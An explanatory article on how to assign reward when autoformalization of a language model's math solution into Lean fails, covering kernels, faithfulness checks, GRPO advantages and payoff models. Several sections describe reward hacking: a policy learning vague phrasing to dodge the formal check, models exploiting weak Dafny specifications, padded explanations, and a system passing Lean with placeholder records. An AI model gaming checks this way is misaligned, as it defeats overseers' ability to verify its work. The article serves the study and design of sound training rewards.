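# Assigning reward when autoformalization of a model's solution fails

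## How a proof assistant turns a written solution into a reward

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of mathematical text from a natural language into a formal language that a computer can check. Some researchers use it to train language models. A model writes a solution in English, a second model translates all or part of it into the language of a proof assistant, and the first model receives a reward if the proof assistant accepts the translation. This method needs no human grader or answer key. But the translation often fails, or produces a statement for which no proof is found. The designer must still decide how to score these attempts, and the choice affects what the model learns. The designer can give zero reward, impose a penalty, exclude the attempt from training, or use a weaker judge such as another language model.

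Two terms recur throughout. The *policy* is the language model in training, whose solutions receive the reward. The *autoformalizer* is the model that translates.

### What a proof assistant guarantees

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematics in a formal language and checking it. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) lists Isabelle, Lean, Rocq and Mizar among the languages that autoformalizers target. Proof assistants check formal proofs, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines as proofs that have passed an exhaustive check at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

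A small component called the kernel does this checking. In Isabelle, theorems are a protected data type, and only the kernel's rules of inference can create one. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) describes this design, which follows an idea of the computer scientist Robin Milner. Lean instead builds a complete proof object and then passes it to the kernel. The course notes *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* compare this approach with the older one. Under both designs, nobody has to trust the program that found the proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* makes this point about tactics, the small programs that automate steps of a Lean proof. They can be arbitrarily complicated because they only produce something for the kernel to check. Similarly, a language model that writes proofs can be wrong most of the time, and any proof the kernel accepts still counts.

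Kernels do have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura, traced the error to a missing check in the kernel (*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, 2026), and the developers fixed it within an hour of the report. An outdated copy of a second, independent kernel had also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. By October Lean shipped with four additional kernels, one of which has a machine-checked proof of its own consistency (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). Such errors are serious but rare, and developers can repair them.

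The bigger gap for a reward is that the kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement matches the meaning of the English text. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) builds a deliberate example of this from Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 + 3 − 20 is 0. The paper replaces an exact equation with a subtraction of this sort, so the pair (3, 3) satisfies the formal condition for every even number from 6 up. All six kernel checks passed. Lean's developers offer a tool, comparator, that compares a submitted theorem with a trusted statement of the problem, but someone has to supply and vet that statement, according to the manual page *Validating a Lean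 Proof* in the Lean Language Reference. An autoformalization pipeline has no trusted statement to start from and generates its own formal statement.

### From a word problem to a verdict

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete example from its training pipeline. The problem is to find the maximum value of xy(72 − 3x − 4y), where x and y are positive real numbers with 3x + 4y < 72. A policy might write that 3x, 4y and 72 − 3x − 4y are positive and add up to 72, so their product is largest when each equals 24, which gives x = 8, y = 6 and a maximum of 1152.

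The autoformalizer takes the problem and the answer and produces a Lean statement. The lines below are equivalent to the example's statement, but the conditions are in a different order, a placeholder replaces the proof, and comments (after the double dashes) mark where the process can stop.

```lean
theorem largest_value :
    sSup {z : ℝ | ∃ x y : ℝ, z = x * y * (72 - 3*x - 4*y) ∧
      0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 3*x + 4*y < 72} = 1152 := by
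  -- STOP 1: the statement does not parse or type-check
  -- STOP 2: it type-checks, but a checker finds that it means something else
  sorry
  -- STOP 3: no proof turns up to replace "sorry"
```

ℝ stands for the real numbers, ∃ for "there exist" and ∧ for "and". The statement is that the least upper bound, `sSup`, of all values z that the expression can take is 1152. In Lean, `sorry` marks a missing proof.

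Lean first checks the statement's syntax and types. The statement must parse, and each expression must have a type that fits its place, so a comparison between a number and a set of numbers would fail. The autoformalizer that Chen and colleagues use gets up to eight tries. It produced a valid statement for 477 of the 500 problems in MATH500, a standard test set, but for only two thirds of the problems from AIME 2025, a harder competition. If every try fails, there is nothing to prove. Passing means little by itself, because a well-formed statement can be false or describe a different problem.

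**Faithfulness check.** A *faithful formalization* is a formal statement that means the same as the text it translates. Mensfelt and colleagues distinguish the criterion, equivalence in meaning, from a computable test that approximates it. A pipeline can only run the test, which is usually another language model that compares the two versions. Some systems run the test in a loop. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) instructs its model to revise a statement until it passes the syntax check and then the check of meaning.

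The example shows that judging whether a statement is faithful can require fine distinctions. The problem asks for a maximum, but the Lean statement is about a least upper bound, which can exist without a maximum. For instance, the numbers below 1 have a least upper bound of 1 but no maximum. The difference does no harm here because x = 8 and y = 6 reach 1152, but the Lean statement does not include the claim that any pair does, so a strict checker could reject it. In a test by Chen and colleagues, about 12 percent of the statements their checker approved were not faithful.

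Leaving out the faithfulness check is worse. In *Magenta*, Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar pipeline, which solves problems but does no training, on the 30 problems of AIME 2026. With the check, it returned proofs for 19 problems, and all 19 certified answers were right. Without the check, it returned 11 proofs, 5 of which certified a wrong answer. The numbers are small, but the wrong answers were clearly certified because the kernel had correctly checked proofs of the wrong statements.

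**Proof search.** A third model, the prover, tries to replace `sorry` with a proof. In the example, it found a proof that uses x = 8, y = 6 to show that 1152 is attainable. The proof then uses the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to show that 324 times the expression never exceeds 72³ = 373,248, so the expression is at most 1152. Chen and colleagues allow sixteen independent tries. Their pipeline confirmed around 30 percent of the correct answers with one try and nearly 90 percent with sixteen. A pipeline also has to block shortcuts, so Leang and colleagues wrap Lean in a filter that rejects any submission that alters the theorem, leaves a `sorry` in place or adds a new axiom.

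**Verdict.** If the policy had answered 1000, the autoformalizer could have written the same statement with 1000 at the end. That statement would be false but faithful to the policy's answer. The prover would fail sixteen times, but only a proof of the negation would show that the statement is false. That proof is easy in this case because x = 8 and y = 6 already give more than 1000, but many pipelines never try to prove the negation. The verifier in *JURY-RL* returns 1 for a proof and 0 for everything else, so a wrong answer and a failed translation both get 0. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system that looks for the first error in a written proof, distinguishes passed, refuted and inconclusive outcomes.

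The same division applies to whole attempts. An attempt is *verified* if the proof assistant has accepted a proof of its formalization. It is *refuted* if its formalization parses and the pipeline shows that the formalization is false or does not follow. It is *unchecked* if the pipeline reaches no verdict because translation or proof search failed.

**Reward.** The last stage turns the verdict into a number, typically 1 for a verified attempt and 0 for a refuted one.

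### Answers, steps and whole proofs

The example formalized only the final answer, as a claim about the problem. The autoformalizer was not given the argument about three quantities that add up to 72. Two solutions that end in 1152 therefore lead to the same Lean statement, whether the reasoning was sound or a lucky guess. Chen and colleagues take advantage of this by checking one answer per problem and storing the result for reuse. In a pipeline like *Magenta*, where the prover uses the informal solution as a plan, the policy's prose can still influence the proof, but not the statement.

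A pipeline can instead formalize each step of the reasoning. This catches errors that a correct final answer would hide, provided that the formal steps match the written ones. If a solution derives b from a and then c from b, a strong prover may prove directly that a implies c, which, as Wang and colleagues point out, leaves both written steps unchecked. Their system therefore splits a proof into small transitions and turns each suspicious one into its own statement. For a split into cases, for example, the statement might be that the cases cover every possibility. On 350 olympiad problems, the system correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any, 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 72.3 percent for the same language model judging without Lean. *LeanPRM* (2026) similarly requires that each written step in its training data correspond to exactly one Lean step and that no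 single automated command cover several claims.

The remaining option is to formalize the whole proof. The usual test of success is that Lean accepts the translation, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) explain in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* why that test is too weak. If acceptance is the goal, the translator can change the argument, and Lean then certifies a proof that the solution does not contain. They report such a mismatch between OpenAI's written proof of Navier–Stokes blowup and its Lean version. A capable prover can also fill gaps that the writer left open, and a pipeline that did this silently would reward work the writer had not done. This appears to be a practical concern, since 24 of the 137 proofs from the user studies of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs in Lean, contained only correct steps but were incomplete.

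The way a solution is written affects its formalization only when the pipeline translates the solution's steps or the whole proof. In those cases, a policy can make its work easier or harder to translate by changing its style. When the pipeline translates only the final answer, the formal statement depends on the answer but not on the wording of the argument.

### How the reward changes the policy

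Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on scores from an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer, a set of software tests or a proof assistant. The model attempts a problem, the check scores the attempt, and training updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

A common way to compute the update is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy makes several attempts at the same problem, eight in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, and the algorithm compares each with the rest of its group. If attempt *i* receives reward rᵢ, its *group-relative advantage* is

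$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \varepsilon}$$

where G is the number of attempts, r̄ is their mean reward, std is the standard deviation of their rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the tokens (the word fragments) of that attempt more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. The algorithm also limits how far a single update can move the policy.

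If two of eight attempts receive 1 and six receive 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each rewarded attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each of the others has about −0.58. A reward of zero in this group therefore pushes the policy away from the attempt. If six attempts receive 1 and two receive 0, the advantages become +0.58 and −1.73, so a reward of zero pushes the policy away three times as strongly. Adding a constant to all eight rewards does not change the advantages, because they depend only on differences within the group.

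If all eight attempts receive 0, the mean is 0, so every numerator is 0 − 0 and every advantage is 0. The advantages are also 0 if all eight attempts receive 1. In both cases the policy learns nothing about the problem from the group, and any update comes only from a small penalty that many implementations add to keep the policy close to its starting point.

Reward hacking is behavior that raises the reward without accomplishing what the designer meant the reward to measure. It requires no intent from the model, since training reinforces whatever scored well. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) reports reward hacking in models trained with GRPO to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verified reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent and the verifier worked correctly throughout, but the models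 had learned to exploit weak formal specifications instead of writing the intended programs.

In one training run by Chen and colleagues, the pipeline failed to verify the policy's most common answer 47 percent of the time at the start and 29 percent of the time at the last checkpoint they report. Some of those answers were right and some were wrong, but the pipeline could not distinguish them. The advantage formula still requires a reward for every attempt in the group, so the designer must choose one for unchecked attempts without a verdict to base it on. This is the *default reward*.

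## What a failed formalization says about the solution

If a pipeline gives a reward of 1 to verified attempts and 0 to all others, at least five different outcomes receive 0. Correct and incorrect solutions can both end in any of these outcomes.

| Outcome | How a correct solution can end there | How a wrong solution can end there |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax or type error: Lean rejects every statement that the autoformalizer writes | The autoformalizer compares a number with a set of numbers | The solution multiplies two matrices whose sizes do not match |
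| No faithful statement found: Lean accepts some statements, but the faithfulness check rejects them all | The autoformalizer keeps leaving out the condition that x is positive | The solution is too vague to translate into a definite claim |
| Definition missing from the library: the statement needs a concept that nobody has formalized | The solution correctly bounds a volume in a curved space | The solution gets the bound wrong |
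| Proof search exhausted: the statement is faithful, but the prover finds neither a proof nor a disproof | The claim is true but its proof is long | The claim is false and the pipeline never tries to disprove it |
| Refuted: Lean accepts a proof that the statement is false | The autoformalizer uses whole-number division, which makes 7/2 × 2 = 7 false | The solution gives 1000 as a maximum, but the expression reaches 1152 |

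A failed formalization leaves the solution unchecked unless the formal statement is refuted, and even a refutation shows only that the formal statement is false. In Lean, dividing whole numbers drops the remainder, so 7/2 is 3 and 7/2 × 2 is 6. An autoformalizer that does not mark the numbers as fractions therefore turns the correct equation 7/2 × 2 = 7 into a false statement.

Autoformalization can turn a valid step into a false formal statement, which Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call *error induction* in *FaithformBench*. It can also do the opposite, *silent correction*, and turn an invalid step into a provable statement. In one example, they changed a 45 to a 51 in a correct step that assumes 3ˣ = 5, which made the step invalid. The autoformalizer then declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption,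 so the invalid step became provable. Given the original text, the same autoformalizer correctly made x a real number.

### Gaps in the library

Lean pipelines build on Mathlib, a community library of definitions and theorems. *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) collected 321 undergraduate and graduate problems, but stated only 298 of them in Lean and set the other 23 aside because of gaps in Mathlib. Some candidate problems came from Riemannian geometry, the study of curved spaces, where Mathlib lacked specialized definitions and standard results such as the Bishop–Gromov inequality.

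This inequality limits how fast the volume of a ball grows with its radius. Ricci curvature measures how volumes in a space differ from those in flat space. If it is nowhere negative in a complete n-dimensional space, for example, doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by at most 2ⁿ. A solution that derives this bound from the inequality in one line is correct, but the autoformalizer cannot state the claim without the missing definitions.

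Some pipelines can supply missing definitions. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami et al., 2026) describes a system that writes these definitions first and tests each one by trying to prove familiar facts about it. The system formalized the main theorems of seven research papers. A correct solution that goes unchecked in one pipeline could therefore pass in another.

A gap in Mathlib can also lead to code that passes the checks without proving the intended result. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents a system for long formalization projects, reports an attempt to formalize OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. The disproof needs algebraic number theory that Mathlib mostly lacks. The system replaced the missing number theory with a dummy record filled with placeholder values. Lean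 accepted the code, although the code proved nothing about the real objects. The run stalled later, when the geometric steps needed those objects.

### Failure as evidence

Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that "missing formal evidence is not evidence of mathematical falsehood". Suppose Lean has proved one answer to a problem and reached no verdict on a rival. The formal statement it proved may not faithfully represent the original, so either answer could still be right, and no rule that uses only the pipeline's records can guarantee choosing the correct one.

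This argument rules out certainty, but a reward needs only a probability. Failure is evidence of error whenever wrong attempts fail more often than correct ones, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Suppose that 60 percent of a policy's attempts are correct, and that the pipeline reaches no verdict on 20 percent of the correct attempts and 50 percent of the wrong ones. Then

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{unchecked})=\frac{0.6\times 0.2}{0.6\times 0.2+0.4\times 0.5}=\frac{0.12}{0.32}=0.375$$

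Failure lowers the probability that the attempt is correct from 0.6 to 0.375. If the pipeline fails on 20 percent of both correct and incorrect attempts, the probability stays at 0.6 and failure carries no information about correctness. For a given share of correct attempts, only the ratio of the two failure rates matters, so rates of 2 percent for correct attempts and 5 percent for incorrect ones also give 0.375.

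The result depends on whether the pipeline tries to refute statements. A pipeline that does not, like that of Chen and colleagues, would leave all the wrong attempts in the example unchecked, assuming it verified none by mistake. The probability that an unchecked attempt is correct would then fall to 0.12/0.52, or about 0.23. A pipeline that proves negations removes wrong attempts from the unchecked pool, so the remaining attempts are more likely to be correct.

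A single default reward also discards information by treating different causes of failure alike. Suppose that translation fails on 15 percent of both correct and wrong attempts, and that proof search fails on a further 5 percent of the correct attempts and 35 percent of the wrong ones. The totals are again 20 and 50 percent. But an attempt that failed in translation is still correct with probability 0.6, while one that failed in proof search is correct with probability 0.18.

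### Topic, writing and reasoning

A problem's topic and difficulty affect every attempt at it. Bourigault and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each of 378 problems from MATH500 and measured the share whose final answer Lean proved. The share averaged 31 percent in number theory and 23 percent in algebra, but only 5 percent in calculus and analysis. The share also fell from 44 percent on the easiest problems to 16 percent on the hardest.

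Autoformalization succeeds even less often in advanced mathematics. *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark drawn from 103 graduate textbooks, reports that strong baseline methods correctly formalized 10.5 percent of its statements. Errors in the textbooks can explain only a small share of the failures.

Hard problems tend to produce both more wrong attempts and more failed formalizations, so formalization failure can correlate with error across a dataset even if it does not distinguish right from wrong attempts at any single problem. Group-relative training compares attempts at the same problem, so the two failure rates in Bayes' rule should also come from attempts at the same problem.

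When a pipeline formalizes a solution step by step, a correct step can fail because of how it is written. In *LeanSide*, which checks students' proofs, a student might write the matrix factorization P = UΣV without giving the sizes of the matrices. People fill in such details by convention, but the system could treat the symbols as real numbers, and the correct step then failed. Other correct steps failed because they belonged to an uncommon strategy that the system's small library of helper lemmas didn't support.

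Provers are also sensitive to how a problem is formulated. Yuan and colleagues had experts rewrite 30 problems so that they looked different but required the same mathematics. In one original, the task is to prove that the weighted averages of three points fill a certain triangle. In the rewritten version, it is to prove that this triangle is the smallest convex set containing the points. Goedel-Prover-V2, the most accurate prover in their main comparison, solved six problems only in their original form and none only in their rewritten form. The rewriting changed the Lean statements as well as the English, so this is evidence about formulation in general and only indirectly about a solution's prose.

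An error in the reasoning can directly cause formalization to fail. A false statement has no proof, and a forgotten transpose can leave two matrices with incompatible sizes, which Lean rejects as a type error. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues found a gap in a published computer science proof by formalizing it.

Autoformalizers often correct an error in a solution while translating it. Cornish and colleagues tested this with 12,784 steps from solutions that human annotators had marked error-free. They used a language model to make an invalid version of each step, ran both versions through eight autoformalizers, and had a prover try to prove each resulting statement and its negation. All four specialized autoformalizers silently corrected many invalid steps, while the four general-purpose models did so less. Goedel, the specialized autoformalizer that best preserved valid steps, was also the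 most prone to correcting invalid ones on the three hardest of the four datasets.

In *LeanSide*, the system mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 wrong ones. It retries until Lean accepts the formal statement. In 12 cases, a small error had made the statement ill-typed, and the system corrected the error despite instructions to preserve mistakes. Repairs like these turn failures into *false acceptances*, in which a wrong solution is rewarded as correct. Because wrong solutions then fail to formalize less often, failure is weaker evidence of error than it would be under faithful translation.

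### How often correct work fails

The *LeanSide* user studies measured *false rejections*, in which a correct solution is denied its reward, in this case a passing mark. Twenty-three participants from a university linear algebra course wrote and revised proofs in two-hour sessions. Two researchers who knew the course graded the 137 submitted proofs, and the instructor settled disagreements on the sessions both had graded. Of the 56 fully correct proofs, the system marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, a false rejection rate of 27 percent.

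A failed formalization was still strong evidence that a proof was wrong in this setting. About 41 percent of all the proofs were correct, and the system passed very few of the 81 incorrect ones. If it had flagged all 81, 15 of the 96 flagged proofs, or 16 percent, would have been correct. The sample is small, and many submissions were revisions of the same proof. The setting was also favorable, because the developers had built the lemma library around the course's problems and tested it on full-credit exam proofs.

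When every step must pass, a longer correct solution is more likely to fail than a shorter one, because each step adds another chance of false rejection. The system rejected 40 of the 1,020 correct steps it had translated faithfully, or about 4 percent. The proofs averaged between eight and nine steps. If each step had an independent 4 percent chance of false rejection, a correct eight-step proof would have a 28 percent chance of having at least one step rejected.

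Correct answers failed far more often in Bourigault and colleagues' pipeline, which used a general 7-billion-parameter coding model to formalize answers and a fixed set of automated Lean commands to prove them. They grouped the sampled solutions by final answer and tried to formalize up to four answers per problem, 1,403 in total.

| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No usable formalization | 741 | 53% |
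| Type error | 251 | 18% |
| Accepted statement, no proof | 271 | 19% |
| Proved | 140 | 10% |

Each problem has only one right answer, so most of these answers were wrong, and the table does not give a failure rate for correct work. The study's other figures do give a lower bound on that rate. The most common answer was right for about 91 percent of problems, or roughly 344 of 378, but Lean proved any answer for only 105. So at least 239 of the correct majority answers, more than two thirds, went unproved.

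Replacing the autoformalizer with Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model specialized for Lean, raised the share of problems with at least one proved answer from 28 to 79 percent on the same solutions. Some of these proofs may concern unfaithful statements. In the original run, only an estimated 43 percent of the proved statements were faithful, based on the study's audit of 45 examples. Still, the proved answer was right about as often with either autoformalizer, which suggests that many of the original failures came from the translation.

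Even a proof of one answer can be poor evidence against another that remains unproved. On ten problems in the original run, Lean proved one answer but not a more common one, and the proved answer was right on only one of the ten.

The *Magenta* study by Leang and colleagues gives a finer breakdown by cause. On AIME 2026, Lean rejected 33 percent of the autoformalizer's statements, the faithfulness check rejected another 45 percent, and the remaining 22 percent passed both. Type mismatches caused about half of Lean's rejections, and syntax errors only 14 percent. The autoformalizer received only the problem and the proposed answer, so none of these failures could reflect a flaw in the written argument.

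Whether formalization fails also depends on the number of tries. With six tries per problem, this autoformalizer found an acceptable statement for about 68 percent of the problems, and it needed about 120 tries to cover them all. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol covered them all within six.

Failures in proof search have similarly mixed causes. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of applied mathematics in Lean, attributes most failed proofs to a combination of missing or misused library material, type constraints and incomplete planning, and finds few isolated syntax errors. Sometimes the formal statement is at fault. *M2F* (2026), a system that formalizes textbooks and papers, left four problems of one benchmark unsolved in its automatic runs. One of the four had an inconsistent formal statement that nobody could have proved, and language models asked to check the statement's meaning had missed the inconsistency.

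### Attributing a failure to its cause

If a pipeline could identify the cause of each failure, it could penalize errors in the reasoning without penalizing failures of translation. When a proof attempt fails, *Magenta* uses a language model called the error judge to identify the cause. The judge reads the problem, the solution, the formal statement, the failed proof and Lean's error message, then labels the failure as mathematical or as a problem with the Lean code. The solver writes a new solution if the failure is labeled mathematical, and the prover repairs the proof if it is labeled a code problem.

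In one example, the problem asks how many functions from a six-element set onto itself return every element to its starting place after six applications. The solver misread six as seven and answered 1. The formal statement kept the six applications and gave the count as 1, so it was false but faithful to the solver's answer. The prover then wrote a proof about seven applications. The error judge labeled the failure mathematical, and on the next try the solver found the correct count, 396, which Lean verified.

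The judge's instructions favor blaming the code. The judge may attribute a failure to the mathematics only if the solution is false or insufficient and the error message shows the defect. It must label ambiguous cases, and proofs that are merely difficult, as code problems. This makes sense for *Magenta*, which does no training, because a mistaken code label leads only to another round of proof repair. If a designer used the same labels to exempt failures from a penalty, every wrong solution with an ambiguous error message would also be exempt.

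The accuracy of the judge's labels is uncertain. Leang and colleagues found that the full feedback loop solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, while independent retries solved one. This comparison tests the loop as a whole, so it does not measure how often the judge attributes a failure to the right component. They also break down 14 failures labeled as mathematical. Most involved misread problems, unsupported steps or faulty calculations, but the listed cause for two was that repeated repairs of the Lean code had not worked. In those two cases, the judge may have treated persistent formal failure as evidence against the mathematics, which is the inference that error attribution is supposed to avoid.

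Without reliable labels, a designer has to base the default reward on the overall probability that an unchecked attempt is correct, and training changes that probability. Suppose the policy in the Bayes example improves until 90 percent of its attempts are correct, while the failure rates stay at 20 and 50 percent. The probability that an unchecked attempt is correct then rises from 0.375 to 0.78, so a penalty that fell mostly on wrong attempts at the start of training now falls mostly on correct ones. The failure rates can also change, because the policy's solutions change in response to the reward.

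## When it pays a model to avoid being checked

Whether training makes a policy's solutions easier or harder to formalize depends on the rewards for solutions the pipeline can check and for those it can't.

### A model of the payoffs

Suppose that a policy's solution to a problem is correct with probability p, and that the policy can write it in two ways. The checkable version states every claim precisely. The pipeline verifies it with probability s if the solution is correct and f if it is wrong. A verified attempt earns 1 and any other checkable attempt earns 0, so this version earns ps + (1 − p)f on average. The uncheckable version makes the same argument in steps too vague to translate. The pipeline reaches no verdict and pays the default reward d. When f is close to zero, avoiding the check pays whenever

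$$p < \frac{d}{s}$$

With illustrative values of d = 0.3 and s = 0.8, the threshold is 0.375. If the policy solves a problem 20 percent of the time, the checkable version earns an average reward of 0.16, less than the 0.3 for the uncheckable version. If it solves the problem 60 percent of the time, the checkable version earns more, at 0.48. The incentive to avoid the check is therefore strongest on hard problems, where the policy makes the most mistakes.

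False rejections raise the threshold because they lower the expected reward for correct, checkable work. If s were 0.6 instead of 0.8, and the default reward were 0.3, avoiding the check would give a higher expected reward whenever p was below 0.5.

The model so far assumes that a checkable attempt earns 0 unless the pipeline verifies it. In practice, some checkable attempts also end without a verdict and earn d. Let V be the probability that the pipeline verifies the checkable version and R the probability that it refutes it. In the remaining cases both versions earn d, so the choice makes no difference. Avoiding the check gains d whenever the pipeline would have refuted the solution and loses 1 − d whenever it would have verified it. The average gain is

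$$dR-(1-d)V$$

If every checkable attempt gets a verdict, R is 1 − V and the gain is d − V, as in the first comparison. If 20 percent of correct solutions and 50 percent of wrong ones end without a verdict, and the pipeline judges the rest correctly, the threshold falls from 0.375 to 0.21. If the pipeline never refutes a solution, R is 0 and avoiding the check does not raise the expected reward for any d below 1.

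This last result requires the pipeline to give all unchecked attempts the same reward. If it instead gives a reward of d when translation fails but 0 when proof search fails, a failed proof search earns the same reward as a refutation, and the policy again has an incentive to block translation.

### Replacing the default reward with a judge

A designer can send unchecked attempts to a fallback judge instead of paying a fixed amount. Suppose the judge passes correct work with probability r and wrong work with probability e. The uncheckable version now earns pr + (1 − p)e. Compared with the checkable version, it gains

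$$p(r-s)+(1-p)(e-f)$$

If the judge is more lenient than the formal check on both correct and wrong work, r exceeds s and e exceeds f. The gain from avoiding the check is then positive at every p. A language-model judge could easily be more lenient in both cases, since it can accept correct arguments that are hard to formalize and can miss errors that a proof attempt would expose.

The designer can reduce the incentive by multiplying the judge's score by a discount factor below 1. The table uses the illustrative values s = 0.8, f = 0.02, r = 0.95 and e = 0.3.

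| Chance that the solution is correct | Average reward from the formal check | Average reward from the judge | Largest factor that removes the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Weaker solutions need a steeper discount because they benefit most from the judge's leniency toward errors. With a factor of 0.66, a solution with a 10 percent chance of being correct earns about 0.24 from the judge, more than twice what it earns from the formal check. A factor of 0.27 removes the incentive to avoid the formal check, but a correct solution that truly cannot be formalized then earns only about 0.26 on average.

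This problem can arise even if both graders are informative. *Rate or Fate* (2026) analyzes noisy verifiers using the rate at which they accept correct work minus the rate at which they accept wrong work. If this difference is positive, errors mostly slow training down, but if it is zero or negative, training stagnates or makes the policy worse. In the example above, the difference is 0.78 for the formal check and 0.65 for the judge, so either grader alone should improve the policy. The incentive to avoid the check appears only when the policy's writing determines which grader scores the solution.

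### Why no intent is needed

A policy can learn to avoid the check without representing the checker. Suppose it makes eight attempts at a hard problem and all eight are wrong. Six state their false claims plainly, and the pipeline refutes them. The other two happen to include the phrase "the result follows by a standard argument", which the autoformalizer cannot translate. If refuted attempts receive a reward of 0 and untranslatable ones receive a default of 0.3, the group's mean reward is 0.075. The two vague attempts each have a group-relative advantage of +1.73, and the six plain ones each have −0.58.

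The update therefore makes the vague phrase more likely, although the phrase did not improve the mathematics. If the phrase keeps coinciding with above-average rewards on other problems, the policy will use it more often. If d were 0, all eight attempts would earn the same reward and the group would have no effect.

Verified attempts counteract this. In a group with one verified, two unchecked and five refuted attempts, the mean reward is 0.2, and the unchecked attempts still score above it. With two verified, two unchecked and four refuted, the mean rises to 0.325, and the update pushes the policy away from the unchecked attempts.

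### Failures that the policy can influence

A policy can learn to avoid being checked only if its own behavior affects whether formalization fails. If Mathlib lacks a definition that the problem itself requires, every attempt at that problem gets the same default reward, so the policy learns nothing from that group of attempts.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested how the type of checking error affects training. They trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain decisions made by access-control rules. They could compute exactly which facts each decision depended on and so compare the training reward with an explanation's true quality. One flawed checker rewarded the model for citing enough facts to determine the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when only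 three mattered. The checker's score reached 0.94, while true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Random errors weakened the training signal but did not produce this kind of exploitation.

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that a policy exploits a checker's leniency when it can reach the behavior that the checker overrates. By this reasoning, a default reward is riskier when vague writing causes the failures than when random translation errors do. The overall failure rate would not distinguish these two cases. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) similarly found that different patterns of systematic checking error could delay training, halt its progress or make it collapse, and that average error rates did not predict which.

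A policy can make a step harder to check in many ways. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) requires each step of a logical argument to state its conclusion, the earlier statements it depends on and the rule that connects them. A policy that writes ordinary prose can leave out any of these. It can also use notation whose meaning depends on context, or leave an assumption implicit, such as that a ring is commutative or a set is nonempty (*AIProver*, 2026). The autoformalizer then has to recover the missing assumption and gets no signal if it guesses wrong.

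A vague solution can still receive a verdict. In the user studies of *LeanSide*, some vague or ambiguous steps led the autoformalizer to produce a stronger claim than the student had meant. If that claim is true, a prover may verify it, and the policy then receives credit for an argument it never made. Vagueness can therefore raise f as well as the number of unchecked attempts.

Some formalization failures depend on both the problem and the policy. A geometry problem might have an algebraic solution that Mathlib supports and a geometric one that needs definitions Mathlib lacks. The policy chooses between them. A reward that discourages unchecked attempts would steer it toward algebra, even though choosing the geometric solution is not evasive.

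Even when a pipeline formalizes only the final answer, the policy can influence the result by how it states that answer. For example, it can write "the larger root of the equation above" instead of a number.

### Ranking unchecked and refuted attempts

So far a refuted attempt has earned 0. If it earns c instead, the average gain from avoiding the check becomes

$$(d-c)R-(1-d)V$$

The sign of d − c shows whether the reward ranks unchecked attempts above or below refuted ones.

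When the reward for an unchecked solution, d, is greater than the reward for a refuted one, c, a correct solution that fails to formalize earns more than one the pipeline has shown to be wrong. This ranking is natural if the reward is meant to reflect the probability of correctness. But it also encourages the policy to avoid being checked, most strongly when it is likely to be wrong.

If an unchecked attempt earns less than a refuted one (d < c), a model never gains by avoiding the check, and even a wrong solution earns more when its claims are precise enough to check. However, this penalizes correct work that is hard to formalize. Suppose a verified attempt earns 1, a refuted one earns 0, and an unchecked one earns −0.5. A correct solution that the pipeline verifies less than a third of the time, and otherwise leaves unchecked, earns less on average than a plainly false claim that is refuted.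 The policy could then learn to produce simple errors instead of difficult but correct arguments.

If a solution that can't be formalized earns the same reward as one that is checked and found wrong, a model gains nothing by avoiding the check and loses any chance of having its solution verified. Some software tests already work this way. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, a step scores zero if the build fails or if fewer tests run than expected, so an agent cannot pass by preventing the tests from running.

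*SpecRL* (2026) deals with a similar ranking in training models to write formal specifications for programs. An empty specification, such as one requiring only that "true" be true, always passes the verifier and could outscore a meaningful specification that fails, so the system gives empty specifications a score of zero. In his experiments with Dafny programs, Tan found that partial credit for code that builds encouraged code that built but that the verifier did not accept.

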